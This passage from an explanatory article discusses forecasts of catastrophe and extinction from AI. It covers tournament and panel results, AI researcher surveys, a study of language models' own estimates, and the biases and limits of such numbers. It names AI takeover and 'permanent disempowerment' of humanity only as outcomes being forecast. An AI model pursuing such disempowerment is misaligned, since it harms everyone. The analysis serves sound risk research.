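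More of the tournament's questions will be resolved by 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* mentions questions about the use of nuclear weapons and about health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths, of which both groups expected about two. The institute will then be able to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term risk. Survival until 2030 will be weak evidence of who was right, because most of the tournament's existential risk forecasts for 2030 were very low.

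### Newer surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from May and June 2026, using the same definition of catastrophe as the tournament. The panel considered a slow scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table shows the median expert's probability of a catastrophe caused by AI.

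| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before anything killed 10% of humanity. The institute also calculated the share of all catastrophic risk that each person attributed to AI. It then took the median of those shares, which avoids the problem with dividing medians. The median share among experts was about two-thirds in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one.

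These are forecasts of catastrophe. Applying the tournament's 18% or 25% to them would not give reliable forecasts of extinction, because they were made by different people, who may have different views from the tournament's participants about what would happen to survivors.

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, was conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Respondents gave a median probability of 10% and a mean of 18.3% that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median in the 2023 survey was 5%. For the latest survey, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports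 the latest results.

The question covers both extinction and disempowerment, so the 10% is not an estimate of extinction alone. Each respondent's probability of extinction should be no higher than their answer to the combined question, so the group's median for extinction should be at most 10%. It could be far lower, because someone who expected AI to rule over billions of living people would also give a high answer.

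Some individuals have estimated the risk of extinction alone. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. In the same week, Hinton called 10% over a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Both figures are several times higher than the 3% that the tournament's AI experts gave for the whole period to 2100. Hubinger and Hinton know the technology well, but they are only two people, and both were already known for their concern.

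In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question and got the same 10%. The models' answers add no evidence about the risk. Kauk warns that the answers are not independent judgements and probably echo training data, which includes published surveys of experts.

### No base rate

The probability of human extinction can't be estimated from past frequency, as insurers do for house fires, because humanity has never gone extinct and no AI has ever taken over. Humanity's survival record does put an upper limit on the risk from natural pandemics, but there is no comparable limit for AI. The limit for natural pandemics is 1 in 870,000 per year, or about 0.009% over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, and the superforecasters' estimate of 0.0018% is below it.

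Heidy Khlaaf, who once worked on safety at OpenAI and is now the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, as Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reports. Events will hardly ever falsify a small probability. Suppose somebody in 2022 thought it equally likely that the superforecasters' 0.38% or the AI experts' 3% was correct. If humanity survives to 2100, that person's confidence in the lower figure should become

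$$\frac{0.9962}{0.9962 + 0.97} \approx 50.7\%$$

Seventy-eight years of survival would barely favour one estimate over the other. Khlaaf's objection is therefore correct about the numbers themselves, and it applies equally to anyone who confidently puts the risk near zero. People can test the claims behind an estimate, such as how quickly AI improves or whether it can operate a power station. As with the olympiad question, such tests can show within three years that forecasters were badly wrong.

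### Who answers, and what they are asked

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that AI Impacts' 2023 survey may have been skewed towards alarming answers. Self-selected groups can give extreme answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a public event on AI risk at Harvard where the audience's median answer beforehand was between 40% and 60%. AI researchers had given a median of 5% on the question from which the audience's was adapted.

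Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, replies in its *FAQ* that her invitations described the 2023 survey only as being about the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so few people can have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them. Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Their median estimate was also 5%, so the result cannot be due to worried specialists responding in large numbers.

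That is a good answer to the charge of bias. But if people who can barely remember thinking about the subject give the same figure as everyone else, the figure probably doesn't rest on much analysis. AI researchers also have no special knowledge of whether islanders could survive a hostile AI.

Selection can also work in the other direction, since surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, 2026). Portfolio adds that the latest survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its respondents. The tournament's sample was also unbalanced, because many of its experts had links to effective altruism.

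The wording of the question affects estimates at least as much. In 2023, researchers' median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, but their median for the full automation of every occupation was 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, although they should be close because occupations consist of tasks. In the 2024 answers the gap was still 56 years. Answers about extinction or disempowerment varied less, with medians of 5% or 10% across the 2023 versions of the question, but those versions were all worded similarly. Grace also discusses the worry that people unused to probabilities say 5% when they mean something like 0.01%. Superforecasters are used to probabilities and gave a far lower figure for AI, although they may have had other reasons for it.

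### Why use the numbers at all

Grace defends the forecasts on two grounds, without claiming that they are reliable. First, they record what researchers think. Thousands of them gave a median estimate of 5% or more for extinction or something similar, which shows that people were wrong to assume, as they often had, that nobody who worked in AI was worried about it. Second, governments have to guess anyway, because any decision to regulate a technology or leave it alone depends on some view of how dangerous it is, and a guess is easier to criticise when it is stated. She would rather people responded by studying the danger seriously than by acting on the exact figures.

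The estimates are most useful where the whole range supports the same decision. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 0.38% chance of extinction corresponds to 31 million expected deaths, and a 3% chance to 246 million. A government that accepted either figure would have reason to pay for precautions against AI. The estimates are much less useful for dividing a budget between AI and engineered pandemics, because the best split depends on whose forecasts are used. Superforecasters rated extinction from AI 38 times as likely as extinction from an engineered pathogen, while for the tournament's specialists in the two fields, the factor was only three.
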